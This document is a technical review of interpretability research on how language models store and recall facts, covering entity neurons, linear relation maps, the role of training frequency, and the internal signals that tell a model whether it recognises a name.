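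The researchers then used the result to delete facts. They trained a model to forget that all the basketball players in the data played basketball, and compared changing the lookup layers with changing the layers that two automatic methods selected.

| Layers changed | Forgotten facts, original question | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
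| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All feedforward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |

The figures show accuracy, so a low number in the middle two columns means that the model has forgotten. Changing the layers chosen by attribution removed the answer to the original question, but the model still gave the right sport in a multiple-choice format. After changes to the lookup layers, it mostly failed in both formats, and retraining it on some of the deleted facts restored about 20%, compared with up to 63% for the automatic methods.

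Hase and colleagues found that where a fact is stored is a poor predictor of where an edit will succeed. These results don't contradict that, since changes outside the lookup layers could also suppress the original answer. But they suggest that a change in the lookup layers removes the fact, while a change elsewhere often only blocks one way of reaching it.

For famous names, the lookup may be more readable than *Fact Finding* suggests. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt says about it. They used 200 popular countries, cities and people. For each, they recorded activations on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", scaled them against ordinary text, and ranked the neurons by

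stability = (average activation)² ÷ (spread across prompts)

The top neuron for each entity was its candidate. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Most misspellings and other versions of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on how a name is written.

Some neuron will always rank first for each entity, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that the neuron is specific to that entity. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12.3% of its normal level, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

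Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of all entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, its top five tokens included the right answer 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with a different entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several neurons per entity added only one more entity. The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

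This seems to contradict the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Michael Jordan. The two results come from different models, though, and the effects were weaker in the other six models, which include Llama, Mistral and OLMo. The interventions also differ. Switching off a neuron with activation a and value vector v removes a·v from the stream, while multiplying its activation by −3 changes the stream by −4a·v. The second intervention moves the stream away from Obama four times as far as switching the neuron off, so it doesn't show that the model fails without the neuron.

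The injection test is better evidence, because it shows that one neuron can supply an entity's identity. But it doesn't show that the neuron stores the name of Obama's spouse. Later layers may look that up once they receive the identity, in which case different neurons would still matter for different facts. A model might also have enough neurons to dedicate one to each of a few hundred very famous entities, but not to every athlete in Wikidata.

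Some names don't need an AND. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) split the weights of GPT-2 small into rank-one pieces and looked for the ones the model needs to complete two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. In the first feedforward layer, they found one piece that was active on "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), one on "Bryant" and one on "Woods". Removing these pieces clearly lowered the probability of the right sport. For Bryant, they had to remove both the first-name and the surname piece to get the largest effect, so each name seems to point to basketball independently. "Kobe" is rare enough for an additive rule to work. Two athletes are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that a model may store sports partly in single name tokens.

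The idea of a multi-token embedding also assumes that the last token's vector represents the whole entity. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce a name from that vector. Phi-2 reproduced the exact name in 64% of cases without surrounding text and in 93% with it. Success depended more on how often an entity appears in text than on how many tokens its name has. The paper concludes that the last token does not generally store the full name. This is only a limited objection to *Fact Finding*, because a vector can encode that someone plays baseball without encoding the spelling of his name.

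### What the early layers hand on

By layer 6, the vector at the end of an athlete's name contains the sport in a form that a fixed linear classifier can read. If r is the direction for a sport, x is the vector at that position and c is the average vector, the score is

score(sport) = r·(x − c)

The three directions come from the weights of one attention head and three output vectors, and they are the same for all athletes. They contain 7,680 numbers (3 × 2,560). Layers 2 to 6 have about 250 million weights, most of which probably serve other purposes. Like a relation offset, the classifier can't tell one person from another by itself, so x must already contain the information that Tim Duncan plays basketball, which the early layers put there.

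A general mechanism later in the network is therefore compatible with separate storage for each person earlier in it. The researchers also suspect that the solved example in the prompt raises the scores of all sports, which would be a general boost like the one Chughtai and colleagues found at the last position. If so, the model processes a single sentence using a lookup for the name, a shared mechanism for extracting the sport, and a shared boost for all answers of that type.

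The classifier also produces three scores for someone who doesn't appear in the model's training data. Whether the highest score belongs to the right sport depends on the vector that the early layers built from the name.

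## Relation maps fitted on some subjects and tested on others

In Pythia 2.8B, three fixed directions were enough to read an athlete's sport from the vector at the end of the name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for similar readouts for 47 relations, some with hundreds of possible answers, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They estimated each readout from eight subjects and tested it on others. If a readout for capitals works for countries outside the eight, the model can treat all these countries in the same way, as it would with a relation offset. But the readout is more flexible than an offset, because it multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix before adding a vector.

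### Building and scoring a map

Most of the experiments use GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Hernandez and colleagues took the residual stream s at the last token of the subject's name, after one of the early or middle layers. They also took o, the model's final state at the last position of the prompt, from which it predicts the answer. The layers in between compute a complicated function F that turns s into o. A linear relation map replaces this function with a matrix and a vector:

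o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W is an average of Jacobians. The Jacobian J of F at a given subject lists how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. Near a subject sᵢ, it gives a straight-line approximation of F:

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

W and b are the means of Jᵢ and F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ, respectively, over the eight subjects. The method needs no training, because both terms come directly from the model's computation on the eight prompts.

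The averaged Jacobian W underestimates how much the answer state changes from one subject to another, by a factor of about 4 for capitals and 2.5 for sports. Multiplying W by β compensates for this. Hernandez and colleagues used a single β for each model, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

The first score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. The test included only facts that the model gets right, so a faithful map also gives the true answer. Across 47 relations, the maps for GPT-J had an average faithfulness of 0.43 with β at 1 and 0.59 with β at 2.25. With β at 0, a map produces the same vector for every subject, but the average was still 0.17 because some relations, such as gender, have only two or three possible answers.

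The second score, causality, tests whether the model uses the directions that the map identifies. Suppose a researcher wants GPT-J to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They take Davis's answer state o and the answer state o′ of a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, and run the map backwards to find the necessary change in s:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues add Δs to Davis's vector, let the model finish its run and check whether the top token is now "guitar". The exact inverse of W would amplify noise, because W shrinks many directions to almost nothing. They therefore invert only the strongest directions, 68 out of 4,096 for capitals.

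A high causality score is weaker evidence for a linear readout than a high faithfulness score. The causality test edits Davis's vector to resemble Stevens's, then runs the later layers as usual. If those layers contained a table of musicians, the edited vector could match the entry for Stevens, and the model would still answer "guitar". In the faithfulness test, the map replaces the later layers, so a table there can't supply the answer.

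### Which relations have a good map

The table shows GPT-J's scores for some of the relations. The second column is the number of different answers in the data, and the third is the layer after which Hernandez and colleagues read the subject's vector.

| Relation | Answers | Layer | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
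| Country to largest city | 24 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to language | 14 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

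Almost half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 0.6. GPT-J names the chief executives of many companies correctly, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers. They conclude that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear computation for this relation. The relations with the lowest faithfulness tend to have the names of people or companies as answers, and the researchers suggest there may be too many of these names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

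The map works almost perfectly for comparatives, which mostly follow a rule, and fails for the names of people's fathers, which follow no rule. Capitals are an exception, because the map works for them even though every country has its own.

The capital score, however, comes from only 24 countries. Each of 24 random trials uses eight of them to fit the map and the other 16 to test it. GPT-J answered all 16 correctly, so the list probably contains well-known countries. The 88% is therefore not comparable with the success rate of Merullo's transplant, which covered ten times as many countries and territories.

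The scoring also counts only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look better than it is. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces "University" would match the model in those 54 cases without any information about the person.

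Linearity also varies between models. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map on the vector of a sentence to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence, such as which tense it is in. The predicted probabilities were close to the model's own for Llama-3.1-8B (a divergence of about 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match) but further off for the smaller Gemma-2-2B (0.23). Tense is not a fact about an entity, so this is only weak evidence about capitals. Valer and colleagues also point out that if a model gives nearly the same answer to every question, a map with W set to zero will look perfectly linear, a problem that applies to facts too.

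### A vector alone compared with a matrix

A pure translation adds one vector to the subject's vector and leaves out the matrix. With the matrix, and ignoring normalization, the difference between Warsaw's lead over Beijing for Poland and its lead for China becomes

β(u_Warsaw − u_Beijing)·W(s_Poland − s_China)

The vector b cancels, as any fixed vector would, so any difference between the outputs for Poland and China must come from the two subject vectors, multiplied by W.

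A matrix can also remove differences between subjects, whereas a translation leaves them exactly as far apart as before. Suppose Austria's vector is (1, 1) and Germany's is (−1, 1), where the first entry distinguishes the two countries and the second marks them as German-speaking. For the language relation, W can keep the second entry and delete the first, so that both countries become (0, 1). For the capital relation, W can keep only the first entry, giving (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A matrix can also handle opposites, and GPT-J's map for them had a faithfulness of 0.69.

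Hernandez and colleagues tested the translation by setting b to the average of o − s over the eight subjects and predicting each answer from s + b. This was clearly less faithful than the full map, and they concluded that a good approximation needs both the matrix and the vector.

The result is evidence against a single offset that takes the subject's vector all the way to the answer. It is weaker evidence against Merullo's offset, which acts only in the last layers. A translation from an early layer, like early decoding, also works less well when the model represents a feature differently at different depths.

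Feucht and colleagues found an arrangement between the two. They improved vector arithmetic on Llama-2-7B with a matrix built from heads that copy meanings. This matrix was the same for all relations, and each relation then added only a vector. A second matrix, built from heads that copy literal tokens, improved the arithmetic for word forms. For example, coding − code + dance gave "dancing". Offsets for meaning and spelling therefore seem to lie in different parts of the model's state.

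Translations can also be fitted without using any of the model's layers. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) did this for two-step tasks, such as going from the monument Taq-i Kisra to Iraq and then to Baghdad. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit one vector that is added to the average token vector of the input to predict the output vector of the answer. On the remaining examples, they measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual output vectors.

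Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) gave enough correct answers for the analysis on 12 tasks. The better a translation fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was in early decoding (r² = 0.65). For example, the model gave the birth year of a film's director without the director ever becoming readable. The average over the other models was similar, and a linear map predicted the pattern less well than a translation. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this to mean that the geometry of the vocabulary affects whether a model takes both steps or goes straight to the answer.

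Early-layer lookup can't have helped these translations, because they start from raw token vectors. But a high cosine similarity doesn't mean the translation found the right answer. The output vectors for birth years probably resemble each other, so a vector that leads from films to the region where birth years lie could score well on every film without identifying the correct year for any of them. Fit quality was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (r² = 0.10). The result is consistent with an offset that selects only the type of answer.

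### Maps that work for other relations

If a map encodes its own relation, it should fail on the subjects of a different one. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. The tests covered the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, then a set of 79 that includes deliberately similar ones. They measured how often the map produced the true answer, rather than how often it matched the model's own answer.

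Most maps worked best on their own relation, but many also worked on other relations. GPT-J's maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Maps whose answers are countries also formed a group, although their subjects ranged from landmarks to languages. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country connected with this", rather than specific relations. They found the same groups in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

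Some of the overlap comes from the wording. The map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. In another group of relations, the map only has to copy part of the subject, such as the mathematician's name from the name of a theorem.

The overlap makes the maps easy to compress. The 47 separate matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than a million parameters to generate all of them, and on average it gave more correct answers than the separate Jacobian maps, which scored 0.41. It did worse on new subjects. On the larger set of relations, it answered 42% of held-out facts correctly, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. It did better than this guess in 49 of the 79 relations, equally well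 in 8 and worse in 22.

When Christ and colleagues left out whole relations, the structure produced good maps only for those that closely resembled a relation in the training set. In arithmetic, however, the structure reached 0.96 on unseen additions and subtractions after training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 9". These relations share a rule, unlike relations such as a company's chief executive and a country's currency.

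### Swapping the constant between relations

A map has a constant vector b and a term βWs that depends on the subject, and Rohweder and colleagues tested what each contributes. They first rewrote the map, with a version of b that also includes β, as

βWs + b = mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first part is the average answer state of the reference subjects, so it is the same for every new subject. The second part depends on how the new subject differs from the reference subjects.

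They then combined the constant of one relation with the subject term of another. They tested capitals and largest cities on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and sports and playing positions on 24 athletes. The table shows how often the combination produced the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant.

| Relation supplying the constant | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
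|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map's constant produced 12 capitals when combined with the largest-city map's subject term, as many as with its own subject term. So for these countries, the constant mostly determines whether the output is the capital or the largest city. For Turkey, the subject term would raise the scores of Turkish cities, and the constant would then favour Ankara or Istanbul, depending on the relation.

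This is close to what a relation offset does. By the algebra for fixed vectors, replacing one constant with the other changes Ankara's lead over Istanbul by the same amount for every subject. The constant for capitals must therefore favour cities like Ankara over cities like Istanbul in general. On its own, that constant produced no correct capitals.

The experiment has limits. Even with its own parts, the map gave the right capital for only 12 of the 22 countries, while the model got all 22 right. For largest cities, the exchange reduced correct answers from 12 to 8. The two relations also have the same subjects, and their answers are all cities, so the test might turn out differently for a pair such as a country's capital and its currency.

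### Predicting a map's success without the relation

If the subject's vector supplies the particular answer, the vector alone might show which relations have a good map. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues built a readout that contains no information about any relation. They put a country into the neutral phrase "{} is known for", averaged the Jacobians of several other countries in the same phrase, and applied this average to the difference between the country's vector and the vectors of the others. For Russia, the top tokens should then be associations that Spain and Italy don't share, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". They then checked how high this list ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the country's capital is.

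Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the typical rank of the answer and the faithfulness of the relation's map. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out all relations about one type of subject at a time, such as people. They conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely because its answer is already prominent in the subject's representation. The frequency of the answers in OLMo's training text also predicted faithfulness, but less well.

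The evidence is weaker in the six other models, where the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The lowest value came from GPT-J, the main model of the original study. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, simple early decoding of the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better than the new readout. Rohweder and colleagues also used the same subjects to choose each map's layer and β and to score the map, which probably makes some maps look more faithful than they are.

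The prediction fails for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Maps for gender are faithful, even though people aren't known for their gender, because there are only two answers to choose from. Maps for fathers and mothers, where almost every person has a different answer, do worse than the readout predicts.

Within a single relation, the readout was a poor guide to individual facts, with a median correlation of 0.24. One reason is that the model seems to confuse people with similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the highest tokens included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For Rolf Thommessen, also listed as an actor, the top token matched a law firm called Thommessen. The surname seems to dominate in these cases, so even a perfect map would return the answer for the wrong entity.

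### Probes trained on some people and tested on others

A Jacobian map is computed from the model's own weights, while a probe is fitted only to examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about small transformers, also tests such probes on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The data cover 4,610 subjects (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages) and 42 relations.

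For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe, consisting of a matrix and a vector, on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the remaining 20%. The probe had to turn a subject's vector into the output vector of the answer's first token. This target is stricter than the one Hernandez and colleagues used, which was the model's final state o.

At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.69 for people and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other four categories. The researchers had compiled their list of facts with the language model Claude. To check that the results didn't depend on that list, they repeated the test on T-REx, a benchmark that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts, keeping only facts that each model could recall. In the three models tested, the probe's top-ranked answer was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always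 choosing the most common answer.

The most common answer is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores the subject. A person's name is often a clue to their gender, religion, main language or country of birth, which were four of the seven relations for people. A probe could learn these associations and do much better than the baseline without finding any memorized fact. The same probes on the input vectors, before any layer, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.44 for people. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is a better estimate of what the model's layers add.

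The probes also don't show that the model itself uses the same readout. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in their small transformers, but their evidence from the pretrained models is only correlational.

### Where the ninth capital comes from

If a probe fitted on eight countries gives the right capital for a ninth, then, barring a lucky guess, the ninth country's vector must already have contained that information, because the examples didn't include it. This is the main objection to treating such results as evidence against a lookup table. The early layers may have looked up each country separately, as they seem to do for athletes in Pythia, and the probe would then only be a shared way of reading out the results.

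Several of the results support this explanation:

- When Hernandez and colleagues applied their maps to the subject's input vector, faithfulness was low. The early layers must therefore add something that the map needs.
- In the probes of Ravfogel and colleagues, decodability rose through the layers and was highest about 50% to 80% of the way through the network.
- Maps fitted on prompts with solved examples worked similarly well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The model had thus added the information without a question to answer.

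GPT-J's vectors can contain a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat a false statement twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then had the model complete the statement a third time. The model gave the true answer for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the subject's last mention, the map's top token was the true answer 54% of the time.

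Christ and colleagues replaced the vectors of all subjects and answers with random ones and retrained their shared structure. Small versions could then neither memorize the training facts nor answer new ones. The maps therefore depend on vectors that already contain meaningful information and, at least when they are this small, do not store the facts themselves.

A Jacobian map could also take facts from the model's weights, because W is computed from them. Suppose a later layer has one neuron for Poland and one for China, each inactive for all other countries. When the Jacobian is computed at Poland, only the Polish neuron affects the output, so the Jacobian contains the entry for Warsaw and nothing about Beijing. A map averaged over eight countries would contain only their eight entries and fail on a ninth country. The faithfulness of 0.88 for capitals is therefore evidence against a strict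 lookup table of this kind in the layers that the map replaces, which are all but the first few.

A linear table behaves differently. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent Poland and China, and suppose a component multiplies its input by

M = u_Warsaw pᵀ + u_Beijing cᵀ

This matrix, M, stores one entry for each country. Because the component is linear, its Jacobian is M at every point, so a Jacobian measured at Poland alone also contains the entry for China. A map taken from that Jacobian would transfer perfectly to new countries even though the matrix looks up each one separately. An attention head can work this way when it attends to the same position in each prompt, and the head that Lv and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small may be an example.

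Success on new subjects therefore doesn't always mean the subject's vector contained the answer. Probes like those of Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem because they learn only from the training subjects. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression to the eight examples, and it was less faithful than the Jacobian map. This may mean that the later weights store some of the pairings, or just that eight examples are too few to estimate a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

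Despite the objection, the maps are relevant to the choice between an offset and a lookup. In a pure lookup, the model would store a separate entry for each combination of country and question, so a readout fitted on eight countries would be useless for a ninth. For capitals, languages and sports, the maps rule out such a table in the late layers, unless the table is linear like M.

The maps provide much weaker evidence about chief executives and fathers, because a low faithfulness score has several possible explanations. GPT-J must store the names it gets right, but its early layers may not write them into the subject's vector, or may write them in a form that no single matrix can extract. Late layers could also look up each company after processing the question.

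## Rare, invented and reversed facts

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Zembria, a country that doesn't exist. If the model adds a relation offset, the scores of all capitals rise, and it answers with the capital that already scored highest for that name, perhaps Lusaka because "Zembria" resembles "Zambia". If the model uses per-entity lookup, no key matches the name, and it defaults to a common capital. Both accounts predict a wrong city, so that result can't rule out either one. The training text doesn't contain a capital of Zembria, so even a perfect offset can only return something city-like.

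Rare but real countries don't cleanly separate the two accounts. The transplant on GPT-2 Medium wrongly produced Vienna for Armenia, but a lookup table without an entry for Armenia would fail too. Accuracy should fall with rarity under both accounts, because both require the pairing to be somewhere in the weights. A more useful test is whether the rare facts a model does recall go through the same shared readout as the common ones.

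### How often a pair has to appear in training

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the quality of linear relation maps with how often a subject and its answer appear together in the training text. They took 25 factual relations from the data of Hernandez and colleagues and dropped one, from landmark to continent, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They studied GPT-J and the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. OLMo's training data and checkpoints are public, so they could fit maps at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and count how often each pair had occurred in the same training sequence by each checkpoint.

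Merullo and colleagues measured the quality of a map mainly by its causality (how often an edit derived from the map changes the model's answer as intended). Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subjects' own counts and 0.59 for the answers'. Average causality exceeded 0.9, which they consider nearly perfectly linear, above about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. These thresholds also held at early checkpoints, so a relation that had already passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens very likely had a good map by then.

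These thresholds apply to averages over a relation. Suppose a relation has three countries whose names appear with their capitals 3,500, 90 and 10 times. The average is 1,200, which is above OLMo-7B's threshold, but two of the three pairs are far below it. So the result doesn't show that a country like Tuvalu must appear with Funafuti 1,000 times before the shared map works for it.

One example in the study suggests that subjects within a relation differ a lot. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model on OLMo to estimate how often an answer occurs in the training data from how well the relation's map works. When they applied it to GPT-J, it estimated that "Princess Diana" occurs 5,826 times when the subject was Prince William, but only 131 times when the subject was Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. Over all answers, the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count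 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's answer probabilities.

A correlation can't show that frequency causes the linear map, because common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having fewer possible answers or more single-token answers. Testing this would require changing how often the pairs appear and retraining the model. The checkpoints help a little by ruling out the explanation that a map simply needs a late stage of training.

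Even if frequency does cause the maps, both accounts can explain why. Training could move the vectors of frequent pairs close together, or it could teach the early layers to look those pairs up. The maps probably capture the step from subject to answer rather than memorizing their examples, since maps fitted on eight subjects worked equally well whether or not the model answered correctly for those subjects.

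The star-to-constellation relation is an exception that favours lookup. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included solved examples, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times. The model can therefore recall many rare facts without a good linear map, perhaps through separate entries in later layers. As with chief executives, though, a low map score has several possible explanations.

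### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

A model may also store a rare fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

In the storage test, the model continued a Wikipedia passage that had been cut off just before the answer. In a second version, a question replaced the passage's last sentence. The passages had a median length of 100 words. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of the two tasks. In the recall test, the model answered four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed, and had to pass the same threshold on all four.

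They then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model generates before it answers.

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

With thinking, recall rose by 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. Across the thinking-optimized models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but only about 5% to 20% of those that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models store nearly all the facts in their data and that recall is the main obstacle.

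Whether rarity affects storage or recall more depends on the scale, though. The share of facts that were not stored was 0.5% for popular pages and 5.5% for rare ones, an elevenfold difference. The share of stored facts that the model failed to recall rose from 15.4% to 36.7%, less than two and a half times as much. Rarity therefore affects recall more in percentage points, but storage more as a ratio of failure rates. The recall test is also stricter by design, since it requires success on all four tasks, while the storage test requires success on only one of two.

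A model can complete a fact in its original passage but fail when asked for it directly, which is the most relevant finding for choosing between an offset and a lookup. If the vector at the subject's name always contained the answer, a shared readout should recover it from either prompt. A lookup entry whose key responds to the wording around the fact would produce this pattern. But the passage might also narrow the possible answers, even though Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed easy to guess. Their test uses only the models' answers, so it can't show which layers store the facts.

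### Guessing from a name or from the wording

A model can also give a right answer without having memorized it. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored her birthplace, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024) built separate sets of prompts for these cases and looked at which parts of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models mattered in each.

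The set of answers that rely on clues came from questions about invented people, about whom the model can't have memorized facts. Predictions were kept if they were among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. The clue could be the form of the name or the question itself, as when a model answers "London" whenever it is asked for a person's birthplace. The set of memorized facts came from questions about real subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and included only correct answers with no such clue. This left 1,322 prompts about 191 facts for GPT-2 XL. Guesses were predictions of the right type that did not recur across wordings, and a fourth set contained ordinary sentences without a fact to complete.

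They then repeated the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues introduced, and separately blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of prediction | Where restoring the model's original state helped most | Drop in the answer's probability without attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized fact | Middle feedforward layers, last token of the subject | 80% |
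| Answer from a clue, invented person | No single place | Little or none |
| Guess | Late layers, last position | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, last position | 7% |

The middle feedforward layers at the subject's name matter most when the model recalls a memorized fact. For invented people, Saynova and colleagues suggest the answer comes from late feedforward layers at the last position. Feedforward outputs at the last position in Pythia-2.8b similarly promoted many answers of the right type. Prompts about invented people may therefore show the general part of the mechanism, because the subject-specific part contributes nothing.

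Some of the contrast follows from how the examples were selected. If a model answers "London" whatever the name, blocking attention to the name can't change much. The memorized facts also come from well-known subjects, so the comparison mixes the difference between recall and guessing with the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some clues, such as those in the names of subjects who aren't people.

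They inspected 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies of recall often used. For 510 of them the model probably relied on clues, and 365 concerned subjects so little known that memorization was unlikely. When they mixed equal parts of memorized facts, clue-based answers and guesses, causal tracing again pointed to the middle layers at the subject, although two-thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern when analyzed separately. An average over many correct answers can look like evidence of lookup even when only a minority of them involve lookup.

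### How a model recognizes a name

To answer "I don't know", a model needs some signal that its memory contains nothing about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

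They then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they computed the following score at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

"Do I Know This Entity?" reports directions in the middle layers that separated known from unknown entities for all four types tested: basketball players, films, cities and songs. The direction for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan", to an invented player called Wilson Brown, and to the film title "20 Angry Men", while "12 Angry Men" activated the direction for known entities. Song titles from after the models' training cutoff also tended to activate the direction for unknown entities.

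The signal for whether a name is known is general, since the same direction works for both players and songs, but computing it requires memory of individual names. The rules of English don't determine that "12 Angry Men" is a film and "20 Angry Men" is invented, so the early layers must contain something specific to the real title, either a full entry or just a trace that the name is familiar. This fits the finding that known athletes' names produced larger layer outputs in Pythia.

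Ferrando and colleagues also added the direction for unknown entities to the residual stream of the Gemma 2 2B chat model. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and, in one example, a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities made refusals slightly less frequent, and in another example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, so the model's own signal may have a much weaker effect.

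The signal also affected the attention heads that extract attributes from a name. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the direction for unknown entities reduced their attention even to known ones. An invented country may therefore also fail a test of a relation offset because the model suppresses the step that reads from the name. The test then doesn't show what that step would have produced, so failure on new names may not mean that the model has no general mechanism.

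Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the chat format, the model was given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, and it answered "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said it had no record of him. Their attribution graph suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default in any chat and that features for known entities suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

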